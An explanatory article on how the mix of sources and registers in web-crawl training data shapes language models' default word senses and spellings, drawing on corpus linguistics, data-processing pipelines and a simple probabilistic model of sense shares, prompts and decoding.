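# How the source mix of web crawls shapes the default associations of generative models

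## What default associations are and how web pages become training data

A generative model is a program that produces text or images from a written request, called a prompt. Prompts tend to be short and everyday words tend to have more than one meaning, so the model has to fill in what the prompt leaves open. For example, "bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and the prompt "explain bat" doesn't indicate which. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) tested this word on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. When they asked for a definition, the model gave several meanings, including the animal and the sports equipment, but when they asked for a simplified definition, it gave only the animal.

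The pattern held across five language models and their set of 164 English words with several meanings. They counted an answer as complete if it covered every meaning or signaled that there might be others. Depending on the model, 69% to 84% of answers to the ordinary question were complete. When the prompt asked for an explanation fit for a five-year-old, 1% to 16% were complete, and the less common meanings dropped out more often than the prominent ones. A short answer usually shows which meaning a model defaults to, which can be hard to tell from a long one.

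A **default association** is what a model links to a term when the prompt gives no guidance. Some defaults concern meaning. "Bat" has several meanings, and the one the model falls back on is the word's **default reading**. Other defaults concern form, such as whether a model writing in English uses "color" or "colour". Others concern the typical instance. "A nurse", "breakfast" and "a house" are hardly ambiguous, but a story or picture needs a nurse of some age and sex, a particular plate of food, and a building in the style of some part of the world. Some default is unavoidable in all these cases, but which one the model uses can vary.

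Models pick up most of these defaults in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and developers seldom write them in by hand. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This happens trillions of times. After the words "the bat", some pages continue with a cave and others with a pitcher, and the model will probably favor the more frequent continuation when nothing else in the prompt indicates which is meant. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant through further training on instructions, human preferences and rewards. It can also change defaults, but it starts from the ones learned in pretraining.

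### Source, register and topic

The mix of pages in a web crawl can be described by source, topic and register. A page's **source** is the website or named dataset that its text comes from, and its **register** is the variety of text it belongs to, defined by situation of use, such as news, reviews or forum talk. For a baseball bat listed on eBay, the source is ebay.com, the topic is sport and the register is a sales pitch. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into nine main registers, and the listing would fall under the one for advertisements and commercial sites. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses 24 topics and 24 formats, where "format" covers style, intent and venue and so is close to register. In that scheme, the listing is a Product Page under Sports & Fitness. A Wikipedia article about bats, the animals, differs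 from the listing in source, topic and register, while a forum thread about which baseball bat to buy shares only its topic.

Topic and format are nearly independent. Wettig and colleagues measured an overlap of about 0.10 between them in a corpus of 200 billion tokens, on a scale where 0 means no shared information and 1 means complete overlap. Websites are too fine a division to be useful for balancing, because the same corpus held 18,500 site names with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. Registers are difficult to separate because a page can fit more than one. The classifier used by Myntti and colleagues can give a page several register labels or none, whereas Wettig and colleagues label each page with only its most prominent format. Research on data mixing calls any of these categories a "domain", so a claim about balancing domains is hard to interpret without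 knowing whether it refers to websites, topics or registers.

The **source mix** of a corpus is the proportion of it that comes from each source and register, and which source is largest can depend on whether one counts documents or tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, list 74 million documents for BookCorpus, a collection of books, and 6.4 million for Wikipedia. Books make up 92% of the documents in the two combined but only 23% of the tokens, because each book "document" averages 17 tokens, about a sentence. Tokens are the better unit here because a model makes one prediction per token, so a long page weighs more in training than a short one. The token share is still only a rough guide to how much each source contributes to a model's exposure to a single word, since a short shop page can repeat "bat" in every line while a long encyclopedia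 page may mention it once.

### From crawl to corpus

Most of this web text passes through Common Crawl, the largest public web crawl (an automated collection of web pages). Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit that runs it in 2007, after leaving Google worried that a single company holding so much data would have a monopoly on innovation. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the nonprofit's director and its main crawl engineer. Baack found that AI training was never its mission and that AI developers became its main users only in recent years. The nonprofit also rejects the popular idea that its archive is a copy of the internet, and does not consider it even a representative sample.

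Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) report in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that Common Crawl's archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion each month. English usually accounts for nearly half of a month's crawl. The archive lacks pages behind a login, including much of social media. In a submission to a British consultation on copyright and AI, Common Crawl estimated that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. That estimate may be high, since the organization has some interest in a high number and several of the biggest companies run their own crawlers. Even if the share were much lower, the crawler's choice of pages would still be the first step that shapes the source mix. Image generators also depend on the archive, which supplied the captioned pictures in LAION-400M, a popular training set.

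Nobody trains on the raw archive. The eBay listing has at least four hurdles to clear first, and each can change the proportions.

**Text extraction** is the first step. The crawl stores pages as HTML, and an extractor removes menus, styling and other clutter to leave the main text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) processed the same pages with three common extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. The differences were not random, since for about 27% of websites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages. One of the three, jusText, generally removes tables, so a listing that gives sizes and weights in a table would lose more of its content than a newspaper report. Models trained on the three versions scored about the same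 on standard language benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring about their general ability. But these benchmarks test for correct answers, so they don't measure defaults such as which kind of bat a model describes when the prompt doesn't specify.

**Language identification** follows. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a large English corpus built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which keeps a page only if a classifier gives English a score of at least 0.65. This step obviously changes the balance between languages. It may also remove shop pages more often than newspaper pages, because a page of brand names and model numbers gives the classifier little evidence of its language, though that is a guess. Language filtering, a blocklist of adult sites and some basic quality rules left FineWeb with about 36 trillion tokens.

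**Deduplication** can remove better text than it keeps. Penedo and colleagues used overlapping five-word sequences to find documents that were at least about 75% alike, and kept one from each cluster. If forty sellers paste in the same manufacturer's description, this should reduce most of the forty listings to one. At first they compared all the snapshots with one another, working back from the newest, and 4 trillion tokens remained. This removed about 90% of the text in one snapshot from 2013, and the text that remained was worse than the text removed, with more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting. A plausible reason is that good pages that stayed online appeared again in later snapshots, so deduplication removed them from the old snapshot and left the pages that soon disappeared.

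FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately because doing so left 20 trillion tokens and gave better benchmark scores. However, a long-lived page can then enter the corpus repeatedly, which effectively gives it extra weight. Deduplication methods vary between projects and sometimes within one. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a multilingual collection, deduplicates English, Russian and Chinese one crawl at a time to save computation, and every other language across all crawls. The source mix in those three languages may therefore have shifted differently from the mix in the others.

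**Quality filtering** comes last, and it is the step that most visibly removes some kinds of writing more than others. C4, a Google corpus from a single 2019 snapshot, drops every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule alone removes around 30% of tokens. It deletes a line like "Maple, 33 inches, free postage" but almost nothing from a match report. C4 also discards any page with a curly bracket, which affects computer code, and any page with a word from a list of obscenities. The obscenity rule was aimed at pornography, but Baack reports that it also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities.

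Newer filters score whole pages with a trained classifier, which changes the mix of topics and formats in the corpus. Wettig and colleagues compared two of these filters. FineWeb-Edu rates educational value, and DCLM-fasttext favors text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Both raised the share of science, health, politics and history, and of knowledge articles and tutorials, but DCLM-fasttext kept far more entertainment, games, comment sections and creative writing. The researchers then matched only each filter's proportions of topics and formats, choosing pages at random within each category. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain and 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. Much of the benefit of a filter that developers adopt for quality can therefore come from reweighting the corpus.

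FineWeb ended up with 15 trillion tokens, and its educational subset with 1.3 trillion. Few projects record how processing changed the mix of registers in their data, though HPLT is a partial exception. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes the dataset's second version, which draws on 4.5 petabytes from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl and includes automatic register labels. Myntti and colleagues chose its deduplicated release over the cleaned one because cleaning might affect some registers more than others. After processing the crawl, developers often add selected sources such as Wikipedia, books or research papers and decide how much of each to use, which is usually the first time anyone sets proportions on purpose.

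### How to measure a default

The most direct way to measure a model's default associations is to give it the same bare prompt many times, have a person or program classify the answers, and count them. Ellinger and colleagues had GPT-4o mini extract each definition from an answer and used a second program to match it to the nearest sense in WordNet, a lexical database. The automatic judge agreed with a human in 93% of 450 cases on whether an answer gave one meaning or several. Nayeem and Rafiei used a similar method to compare American and British English. They asked models questions that contained no distinctively British or American word, then scored short word sequences in the answers by how often they appear in American and British books. When the questions were encyclopedic, 79% of GPT-4o's answers scored as American. Such counts depend on how the software picks tokens. If a model asked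 about the word "bat" gives the animal a probability of 60% and the sports bat 40%, random sampling will show roughly that split, but software that always takes the most likely token will show the animal every time.

Reading the probabilities themselves avoids this problem. The usual measure is **surprisal**, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token *w* after a context *c*:

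surprisal(*w*) = −log p(*w* | *c*)

With logarithms to base 2, a token of probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 and a token of probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, so a lower surprisal means a more expected token. Nayeem and Rafiei wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in a regional form, averaged the surprisal over each sentence, and subtracted the American figure from the British one. A positive difference means the American form is the default. Models often split British forms into more tokens, which could distort the comparison, so they repeated it using only pairs of equal token length. The British version still had the higher average surprisal in all ten models they tested.

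Meaning is harder to detect this way, because "bat" is the same string of letters in both senses. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) studied "may" and "must", each of which can express either a rule (permission or obligation) or a judgment of what is likely. They placed the same sentence after two contexts, one for each sense, and compared the surprisal of "may" or "must". They also averaged a model's internal vectors for each sense and checked which average a new example was closer to. With GPT-2 and sentences without context, this second test correctly classified 99% of the likelihood uses of "may" but only 26% of the permission uses. For "must", it correctly classified 99% of the obligation uses and 8% of the likelihood uses.

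GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, leaned toward each word's predominant sense, the one most frequent in a given corpus. In mostly written American English, "may" expresses likelihood 83% of the time and "must" expresses a rule 84% of the time. In recordings of mothers playing with small children, the other sense of each word is more common. RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words, did not show the same lean. On the same sentences, it correctly classified at least 87% of every group.

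To measure an image generator's default associations, researchers produce many pictures from one prompt with no added detail and count attributes such as which meaning of a word appears, the apparent sex of a nurse, or the style of a house. People or image classifiers label the pictures, and some labels, especially apparent sex, are guesses based on appearance.

None of these measurements shows by itself where a default came from. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms dominate both the six pretraining corpora they examined and the models' answers, as one would expect if the source mix sets the default. But because all six corpora favor American forms, the comparison doesn't show what a model trained on a mostly British corpus would write. This leaves open whether the source mix sets the default, and whether changing the mix would move the default in a way developers could predict.

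## Corpus linguistics: how the use of words differs between registers

The source mix of a crawl can affect a default reading only if different kinds of page use the same word differently. If shops, newspapers and forums all used "bat" for the animal equally often, a model would learn the same thing from any mixture of them. Corpus linguists, who study language by counting features in large collections of text, were measuring such differences long before anyone trained a chatbot on web pages. Most of their work is on grammar and set phrases, and less is on meaning.

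### Placing registers on a dimension

Douglas Biber, a linguist at Northern Arizona University, developed multidimensional analysis, a widely used method for comparing registers. In *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*, Biber and Egbert (2024) explain the method using Biber's 1988 study of 15 written and 6 spoken registers of English. Biber first used a program to count 67 linguistic features in every text, such as nouns, contractions, past-tense verbs and questions.

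He then ran a factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds variables that rise and fall together. A text with many contractions, for example, usually also has many uses of "I" and "you" and relatively few long words. The technique groups such features from their counts alone, without the register labels. Each group is a dimension, and the researcher has to work out what its features have in common.

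Most dimensions have two ends, because some features become rare as others become common. Biber gave each text a score on each dimension, after putting all the counts on a common scale so that very frequent features would not drown out rare ones:

score = (sum of the scaled counts at the positive end) − (sum of the scaled counts at the negative end)

The last step was to average the scores of all the texts in a register.

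Biber interpreted Dimension 1 as running from involved, interactive language to dense information. Contractions, first- and second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs, hedges and verbs like "think" raise a text's score, while nouns, prepositions, long words, adjectives placed before nouns, and a varied vocabulary lower it. "I don't think you'd like it" would score high, and "a preliminary assessment of regional housing demand" would score low. Telephone conversations average about +37, face-to-face conversations +35, general fiction close to zero, academic prose and newspaper reports about −15, and official documents about −18. Register accounts for 84% of the variation in the scores.

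Personal letters score about +20, much closer to interviews than to newspaper reports, so the dimension does not simply separate speech from writing. Nearly every later study of this type has found a similar dimension, including studies of Spanish, Korean, Somali and Czech. The dimension is a poor guide to vocabulary, because newspaper reports and academic prose have almost the same score but are unlikely to use "cell" or "strike" in the same senses equally often. The average scores also hide many differences, since registers vary substantially from text to text and even within a text (Gracheva, 2023).

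### Why an average can mislead

Dictionaries and grammars often describe how a word is used in English as a whole, based on counts from a mixed corpus. Biber (2012), in *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation*, argued that such averages do not accurately describe any register. His examples include the common verbs "have", "make" and "take". In conversation, people have lunch, kids or a good time, make the bed or a phone call, and take a nap or the bus. In informational writing, things have an effect or implications, writers make assumptions and comparisons, and one principle takes precedence over another. Only a few phrases, such as "take advantage of", are listed for both registers.

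Longer phrases differ even more. Biber compared four-word sequences in conversation and academic prose, using about 5 million words of each. Of the 133 sequences that occurred more than 20 times per million words in conversation, such as "I don't know what", only four were equally common in academic prose. Academic prose has its own common sequences, such as "on the other hand" and "in the case of".

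Register can also change how much other factors affect word choice. English speakers can drop "that" from a sentence like "I thought that I would go". Newspaper writers drop it over 70% of the time when both verbs have the same subject, but only about 15% when the subjects differ. In conversation, speakers drop it more than 80% of the time in either case. A rule learned from newspapers would therefore predict a difference that hardly exists in conversation.

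Biber also warns against confusing the share of cases in which people choose a form over its alternative with how often the form appears in a text. Speakers are more likely than writers to choose "the dog's tail" over "the tail of the dog". But newspapers contain about 9,000 possessives of the first type per million words and conversation only about 800, because conversation has far fewer possessives of either type.

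Not all linguists have found large register effects. Stefanowitsch and Gries (2008) measured which verbs are most strongly associated with the passive in speech and in writing, and concluded that the difference did not affect the construction's meaning. Biber objected that their statistic merges the two kinds of frequency, and that it implausibly picked out "be adduced" and "be extruded" as typical of speech. His own simple counts show large differences. "Find" is passive in 46% of its uses in academic writing and 0.8% in conversation, while "allow" is passive in 7.5% of its uses in academic writing and 57% in conversation.

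Biber has the better case on frequency, but the two sides were partly answering different questions. Stefanowitsch and Gries found two verbs, "find" and "work", that tended toward the active in speech and the passive in writing. They didn't count this as a real effect of register on grammar, because the verbs have different senses in speech and in writing. But verbs that change sense in this way are the kind of case to look for when studying default readings.

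These comparisons probably overstate the differences within a web crawl, because conversation and academic prose are near opposite ends of Dimension 1. A crawl contains hardly any transcripts of people chatting at home, and registers that are common on the web, such as news and opinion, are likely to be more alike.

### Labeling the registers of the web

Measuring a crawl's mix of registers requires someone to label its pages. Printed texts are fairly easy to label because newspaper articles appear in newspapers and recipes in cookbooks, but a web page of horse facts for children doesn't come in a publication that identifies its register.

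Egbert, Biber and Davies (2015), in *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*, reworked 78 categories that specialists had collected on a wiki into 8 general registers and 68 narrower ones. They first asked people to choose directly from this list, but agreement was poor. Across ten pilot studies, they replaced the list with a series of simpler questions. Raters decided whether the text started out as speech or writing, whether it was the work of one author (or several together) or a conversation among several people, and whether its main purpose was to tell a story, inform, give an opinion, persuade, instruct, or express something in verse. After answering these questions, they chose a narrower register from a short list.

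The researchers then paid 908 ordinary web users 11 cents a page to classify about 53,000 pages, with four people judging each one. The pages came from Google searches for very common word sequences such as "is not the". The result was the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE).

In *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies (2015) analyzed 48,571 web pages, after excluding those that had gone offline or had too little text. At least three of four raters agreed on the general register of almost 70% of the pages and on the narrower register of about 51%. Narrative was the most common general register, at 31% of all pages, and consisted mostly of news and sports reports. Informational description made up about 14% and opinion about 11%. Encyclopedia articles made up less than 1%.

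The raters split between two or three registers on another 29% of pages. The researchers treat recurring splits as hybrids, such as a blog post that both reports an event and argues about it. This is reasonable for many pages. For example, no single label fits a page about a book that contains a description, an extract, reviews and a link to buy it. But a split can also mean that the categories are vague or that a rater was careless, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

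The four raters agreed least on pages that present information in order to persuade, most of which are meant to sell something. For 4,506 pages, only one rater chose this label, and all four chose it for just 216. This complicates any plan to balance shops against newspapers, because people often can't agree on which pages belong to the shops.

CORE's figure for this register, 1.6% of pages, is also probably too low for a crawl. The researchers left out pages that had fewer than 75 words or were mostly pictures, and a search for "is not the" favors continuous prose over product listings. In the HPLT crawl, where software assigned the labels, commercial pages have about as many tokens as opinion pages.

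Software is the only practical way to label billions of pages. Laippala and colleagues (2023) trained the first deep-learning classifier on CORE, and their best version reached an F1 score of 68%. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. Henriksson and colleagues (2024), whose classifier produced the HPLT labels, extended the scheme to 16 languages and reached about 80%. When they removed pages with uncertain labels, the score rose above 90%, which suggests many errors were on pages that people also find hard to classify.

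Myntti and colleagues describe the performance of such classifiers as nearly human-level, which is a modest standard for register. In *Babbar26 main × genre*, Bournonville, Levy and colleagues (2026) cite agreement scores for CORE's human raters of 0.66 for the main categories and 0.53 for the narrower ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own dataset has only five page types, and two sets of labels matched on 97% of pages, up from 84.5% before they added rules for ambiguous cases. But these types describe layout, so a page of products and a page of headlines can both count as a "List". They also note that existing schemes are incompatible and that categories with similar names often differ in scope, so shares of "news" measured with different schemes are not comparable.

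### Predominant senses

None of this shows directly that word senses vary with the type of text. Computational linguists took up that question because of a practical problem. In the early 2000s, programs that tried to work out a word's sense from its context struggled to beat the crude rule of always choosing its most common sense. The rule works well because most words are used mainly in one sense. But applying it requires knowing which sense is most common, and people had labeled the senses in only a few small collections of text.

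McCarthy, Koeling and colleagues (2004), in *Finding Predominant Word Senses in Untagged Text*, found a way to estimate it from unlabeled text. Their program first finds a noun's neighbors, meaning the words that occur in the most similar grammatical contexts in a given corpus. Each neighbor then votes for the noun's senses, giving more of its vote to senses that are close to it in WordNet, the lexical database. The score of a sense *s* of a word *w* is a sum over the neighbors *n*:

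score(*s*) = Σ similarity(*w*, *n*) × [closeness(*s*, *n*) / total closeness of all senses of *w* to *n*]

In a corpus of sports reports, the neighbors of "bat" might include "ball", "glove" and "racket", which would give the equipment sense the highest score. In a nature magazine, they might be "bird" and "rodent", and the animal sense would score highest. Always choosing the top-scoring sense was right 64% of the time for the nouns in a standard test. The scores can change with the corpus used to calculate them.

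In *Domain-Specific Sense Distributions and Predominant Sense Acquisition*, Koeling, McCarthy and Carroll (2005) had people label the senses of 40 words in three collections: Reuters finance stories, Reuters sports stories, and the British National Corpus, which mixes many kinds of text. Estimates of each word's most common sense were the most accurate, by a wide margin, when they came from text on the same subject. Estimates from the mixed corpus were less accurate but still better than those from the standard hand-labeled collection.

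"Domain" in this work means topic. Both Reuters collections consist of news stories, so their register is almost the same and they differ mainly in subject. Balancing registers would therefore not be enough to balance senses. A corpus could have the intended share of news and still lean toward the sporting sense of "bat" because too much of the news was about sport.

### "May" and "must"

Two of the clearest counts for register concern "may" and "must", which have no particular topic. Linguists call the sense that expresses a rule **root** ("applicants must be over 18") and the sense that expresses likelihood **epistemic** ("you must be tired"). The figures that Başar and colleagues cite for both senses come from three earlier studies:

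| | Mostly written American English | Speech to young children |
|---|---|---|
| "may" | 83% epistemic, 17% root | 44% epistemic, 56% root |
| "must" | 16% epistemic, 84% root | 65% epistemic, 35% root |

The written figures for "may" come from Collins (2007), and those for "must" come from Hacquard and Wellwood (2012). Van Dooren and colleagues (2022) counted the senses in the Manchester corpus, a set of recordings of 12 mothers playing with their two-year-olds.

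The reversal between the two columns is more convincing for "must" than for "may". When Başar and colleagues went back to the annotated recordings, they could find 296 uses of "must", of which 70% were epistemic, but only 32 uses of "may", of which half were. The comparison also mixes register with dialect, since the written texts are American and the recordings were made in England. The use of "must" also varies among collections without small children. In a dataset drawn from European Parliament proceedings and film subtitles, 60% of its uses are epistemic. That figure is rough, because the dataset's creators assigned senses by matching paraphrases instead of having people read the sentences.

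All of these counts show that a model trained mostly on one collection would be trained on a different balance of senses from a model trained mostly on another. They describe only the texts, so finding out what either model would do with a bare "must" requires experiments on models. The surrounding words usually make the sense clear, so a model might learn both senses well from a lopsided corpus. It might also turn a slight lean in the text into a strong one.

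### What counts as a balanced corpus

Linguists have long disagreed about what proportions of registers would make a corpus balanced. In *Representativeness in Corpus Design* (1993), Biber considered a corpus that matched the language people actually produce. He guessed that it would be roughly 90% conversation and 3% letters and notes, leaving 7% for newspapers, fiction, academic prose and everything else. Such a corpus might reflect daily life accurately, but it would contain too little of most registers to study them. Biber preferred to sample each register well enough to capture its range, whatever its share of daily use. Researchers can compare registers in a corpus built this way, but an average over the whole corpus depends on the designer's choices as much as on the language.

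The British National Corpus, completed in 1994, has about 100 million words, of which 90% are written and 10% spoken. People talk far more than they write, but the share of speech is small because recording and transcribing it is expensive. For the written part, the designers aimed for about three-quarters informative text and one-quarter imaginative. They chose books partly using bestseller lists and library loans, which gave some weight to what people read as well as what they write.

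A corpus weighted by what people write can differ greatly from one weighted by what they read. In the first, a private email counts as much as a newspaper article of the same length. In the second, the article counts 100,000 times as much if it has 100,000 readers and the email has one. A web crawl matches neither, because it lacks private messages and gives a product page that nobody visits the same weight as a popular article of equal length.

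The better principle for a model's defaults depends on their purpose. Weighting by writing makes sense if the goal is to guess what a person typing "bat" has in mind, because people's own messages are the best evidence of how they use the word. Weighting by reading would bring the model closer to the uses people encounter most often, including uses they would rarely write themselves.

A simpler option is to give every register the same number of tokens, but a register that uses a word more often still has more influence over that word's overall pattern of use. In Biber's figures, the verb "allow" is passive in 57% of its uses in conversation and 7.5% in academic writing, but academic writers use it more than eight times as often as speakers do. In a corpus split equally between the two registers, only about 13% of its uses would be passive, which is close to the academic figure and well below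 the average of the two rates, about 32%.

The same arithmetic applies to word senses. Shop pages can use "bat" far more often per token than encyclopedias do, so most uses of the word could come from shops even if both sources supplied equal numbers of tokens. Cutting the shops' share would correct this but also reduce their influence on words they use no more often than other pages do. Because the sources differ in how often they use each word, no single set of proportions can balance them all.

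## Theory: how source proportions turn into a default reading

The calculation for "allow" extends to word senses and to any number of registers. If someone picks an occurrence of a word *w* at random from a corpus, the probability that it has sense *s* is an average over the registers *r*:

P(*s* | *w*) = Σᵣ *q*ᵣ × P(*s* | *w*, *r*)

P(*s* | *w*, *r*) is the share of the word's uses in register *r* that have sense *s*. The weight *q*ᵣ is the register's share of all the word's occurrences. It depends on the register's share of the corpus's tokens, *t*ᵣ, and on how often the register uses the word per token, *f*ᵣ:

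*q*ᵣ = *t*ᵣ*f*ᵣ / Σₖ *t*ₖ*f*ₖ

These equations only describe word counts, so they hold for any corpus in which every page has one register and every use of the word has one sense. Applying them to a model trained on that corpus requires further assumptions.

The second equation shows how a small register can determine a word's most common meaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shop pages supply 5% of the tokens and use "bat" 40 times as often per token as other pages. The shops then supply about 68% of the word's occurrences. Suppose also that "bat" means the sports equipment in 95% of its uses on shop pages and 30% elsewhere. It then means the equipment in 74% of its uses across the corpus, even though most of the text comes from pages where it usually means the animal. Halving the shops' share of tokens would lower this figure only to 63%.

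### A worked example

The counts for "may" and "must" given earlier make it possible to work through a real case. Imagine a corpus that mixes only written text and speech to young children, and let *q* be the share of a word's occurrences that come from the written text. The likelihood sense reaches exactly half of all uses when:

- for "may", 0.83 × *q* + 0.44 × (1 − *q*) = 0.5, so *q* ≈ 0.15
- for "must", 0.16 × *q* + 0.65 × (1 − *q*) = 0.5, so *q* ≈ 0.31

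"Must" still expresses likelihood about 57% of the time when written text makes up 15% of occurrences, and "may" does so about 56% of the time when written text makes up 31%.

One mix of tokens could still even out both words, but only if written text supplied 15% of the occurrences of "may" and 31% of those of "must". The ratio of "must" to "may" would then have to be about 2.4 times as high in writing as in speech to children. The annotated recordings that Başar and colleagues recovered contain about nine uses of "must" for every "may", so written text would need about 22. The ratio in ordinary written English is far lower, so no realistic mix evens out both words.

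The sense counts don't measure how often each register uses either word per token, so converting occurrences into tokens requires an assumption. If written text used "may" three times as often per token as the mothers did, written text would have to fall to about 6% of tokens for the two senses to balance, and nobody would build such a corpus. An even split also isn't obviously a better default, since most people who type requests to a model are using written English.

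### From the corpus to the model

Pretraining pushes a model toward the proportions in its corpus. If 60% of the relevant pages continue with the animal and 40% with the equipment, a model that gives the animal probability *p* has an average loss of −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as estimating the distribution of the training text. According to the paper, the optimal model would match this distribution exactly but would need a prohibitive amount of data. It is therefore an assumption that a real model matches it.

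Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models copy the frequencies in their data by training several from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that copied frequencies would give each solution a 50% probability. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave the correct solution 49%. Smaller models gave it 43.5% to 46.4%, and larger ones, with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, stayed within a percentage point of 50%.

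The match was worse when the errors were random. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution then got 59%. With four different random errors for every correct solution, it got 36%, well above the 20% it would have got if the model had copied frequencies. The established meanings of a common word are probably more like the consistent rule, because each of them recurs in similar sentences. They should roughly keep their shares, while one-off uses may lose some. But I am inferring this about vocabulary from results in mathematics, and Krestnikov's models are far smaller than commercial ones.

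Matching a sense is also harder than matching a token, because a model can express the same meaning in many ways. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, and pretraining never scores that sum directly. Even so, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained models are usually well calibrated on meanings. When about 70% of a model's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, that answer was right about 70% of the time. The researchers argue that a mismatch would leave an easy way to lower the loss, provided the model can predict the meaning of its answer before it starts writing. The calibration broke down when models reasoned step by step or had been instruction-tuned with rewards.

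This only partly supports the assumption. Calibration requires a model's confidence to match how often it is right, which is a weaker condition than reproducing the corpus. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that gives every text the same probability would pass their calibration measure.

### The prompt as evidence of register

A model never reads a word in a vacuum. Even a prompt of one word is a text that begins with that word, which is more typical of a dictionary entry than of a novel. The weights of the registers therefore change with the prompt. If the word comes with a context *c*, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

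P(*r* | *w*, *c*) ∝ *q*ᵣ × P(*c* | *w*, *r*)

The last factor is the probability of that context when the word occurs in register *r*. Suppose a crawl contains two uses of "bat" from shops for every one from an encyclopedia, and the wording of a prompt is ten times as likely in the encyclopedia. The odds are 2 to 1 for the shops before the wording is considered and 5 to 1 for the encyclopedia afterward, which gives the encyclopedia 83% of the weight.

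Changing the source mix should therefore matter less when the prompt already points to a register. In this example, doubling the encyclopedia's token share relative to the shops' would raise its weight from 33% to 50% without a clue in the prompt, but only from 83% to 91% with one.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a theory of this kind to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They treated each training document as the product of a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a Wikipedia biography. The model's prediction is then an average of the predictions each concept would give, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. They proved that, if the concepts are distinct enough, this average converges on the right concept's prediction as the number of examples grows.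 The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, and the distribution they used is much simpler than real text. Register could plausibly be one of these hidden concepts, but they didn't test that.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on text from 32 artificial grammars. They could identify a text's grammar from a model's internal vectors, more easily when the text was longer. They also trained models on data in which half the texts began with labels that partly or fully identified the grammar. Given a five-symbol prompt, a model trained without labels continued grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained with three of the five possible labels. Given 25 symbols, the model trained with labels did slightly better, at 88% compared with 82%.

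This is probably because the model had the labels and did not have to work out the grammar from a few symbols. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a similar pattern on real web pages, where training with each page's address improved benchmark scores only if the prompt included several worked examples. Labeling pages by source may therefore be a poor way to control defaults, which matter most when the prompt is short.

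Prompts that seem neutral can still select a kind of text. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models openings with no topic and let them continue. Expository openings such as "This article presents," led to relatively more text about medicine and biology. After chatty openings such as "Actually," or after bare punctuation, mathematics and programming were among the most common topics. All 16 models had been through post-training, so these tendencies may not come from the crawl. The study measured topics rather than word senses, which might respond differently.

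In the clearest evidence on word senses, GPT-2 largely stopped favoring the predominant senses of "may" and "must" when Başar and colleagues put a clarifying sentence first. But models don't always weigh context as Bayes' rule requires. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested prompts that stated the odds in numbers. Pretrained models tended to be less accurate about those odds when one number was much more common in text than the other, even though a number's frequency in text should have made no difference.

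### How decoding changes the split

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into an answer. Random sampling keeps a 60/40 split between two senses, while always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding) turns it into 100/0. Most software has a temperature setting, *T*, which raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 0.5, a 60/40 choice between two tokens becomes 69/31, and as *T* approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

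With greedy decoding, gradual changes in the source mix cause sudden changes in a model's default reading. In the worked example, if a model matched the corpus and each sense corresponded to one token, its default for "may" would flip from permission to likelihood when written text passed 15% of the word's occurrences. Its default for "must" would flip from likelihood to obligation at 31%. Raising written text from 35% to 95% would change neither default, although the probabilities would change a great deal.

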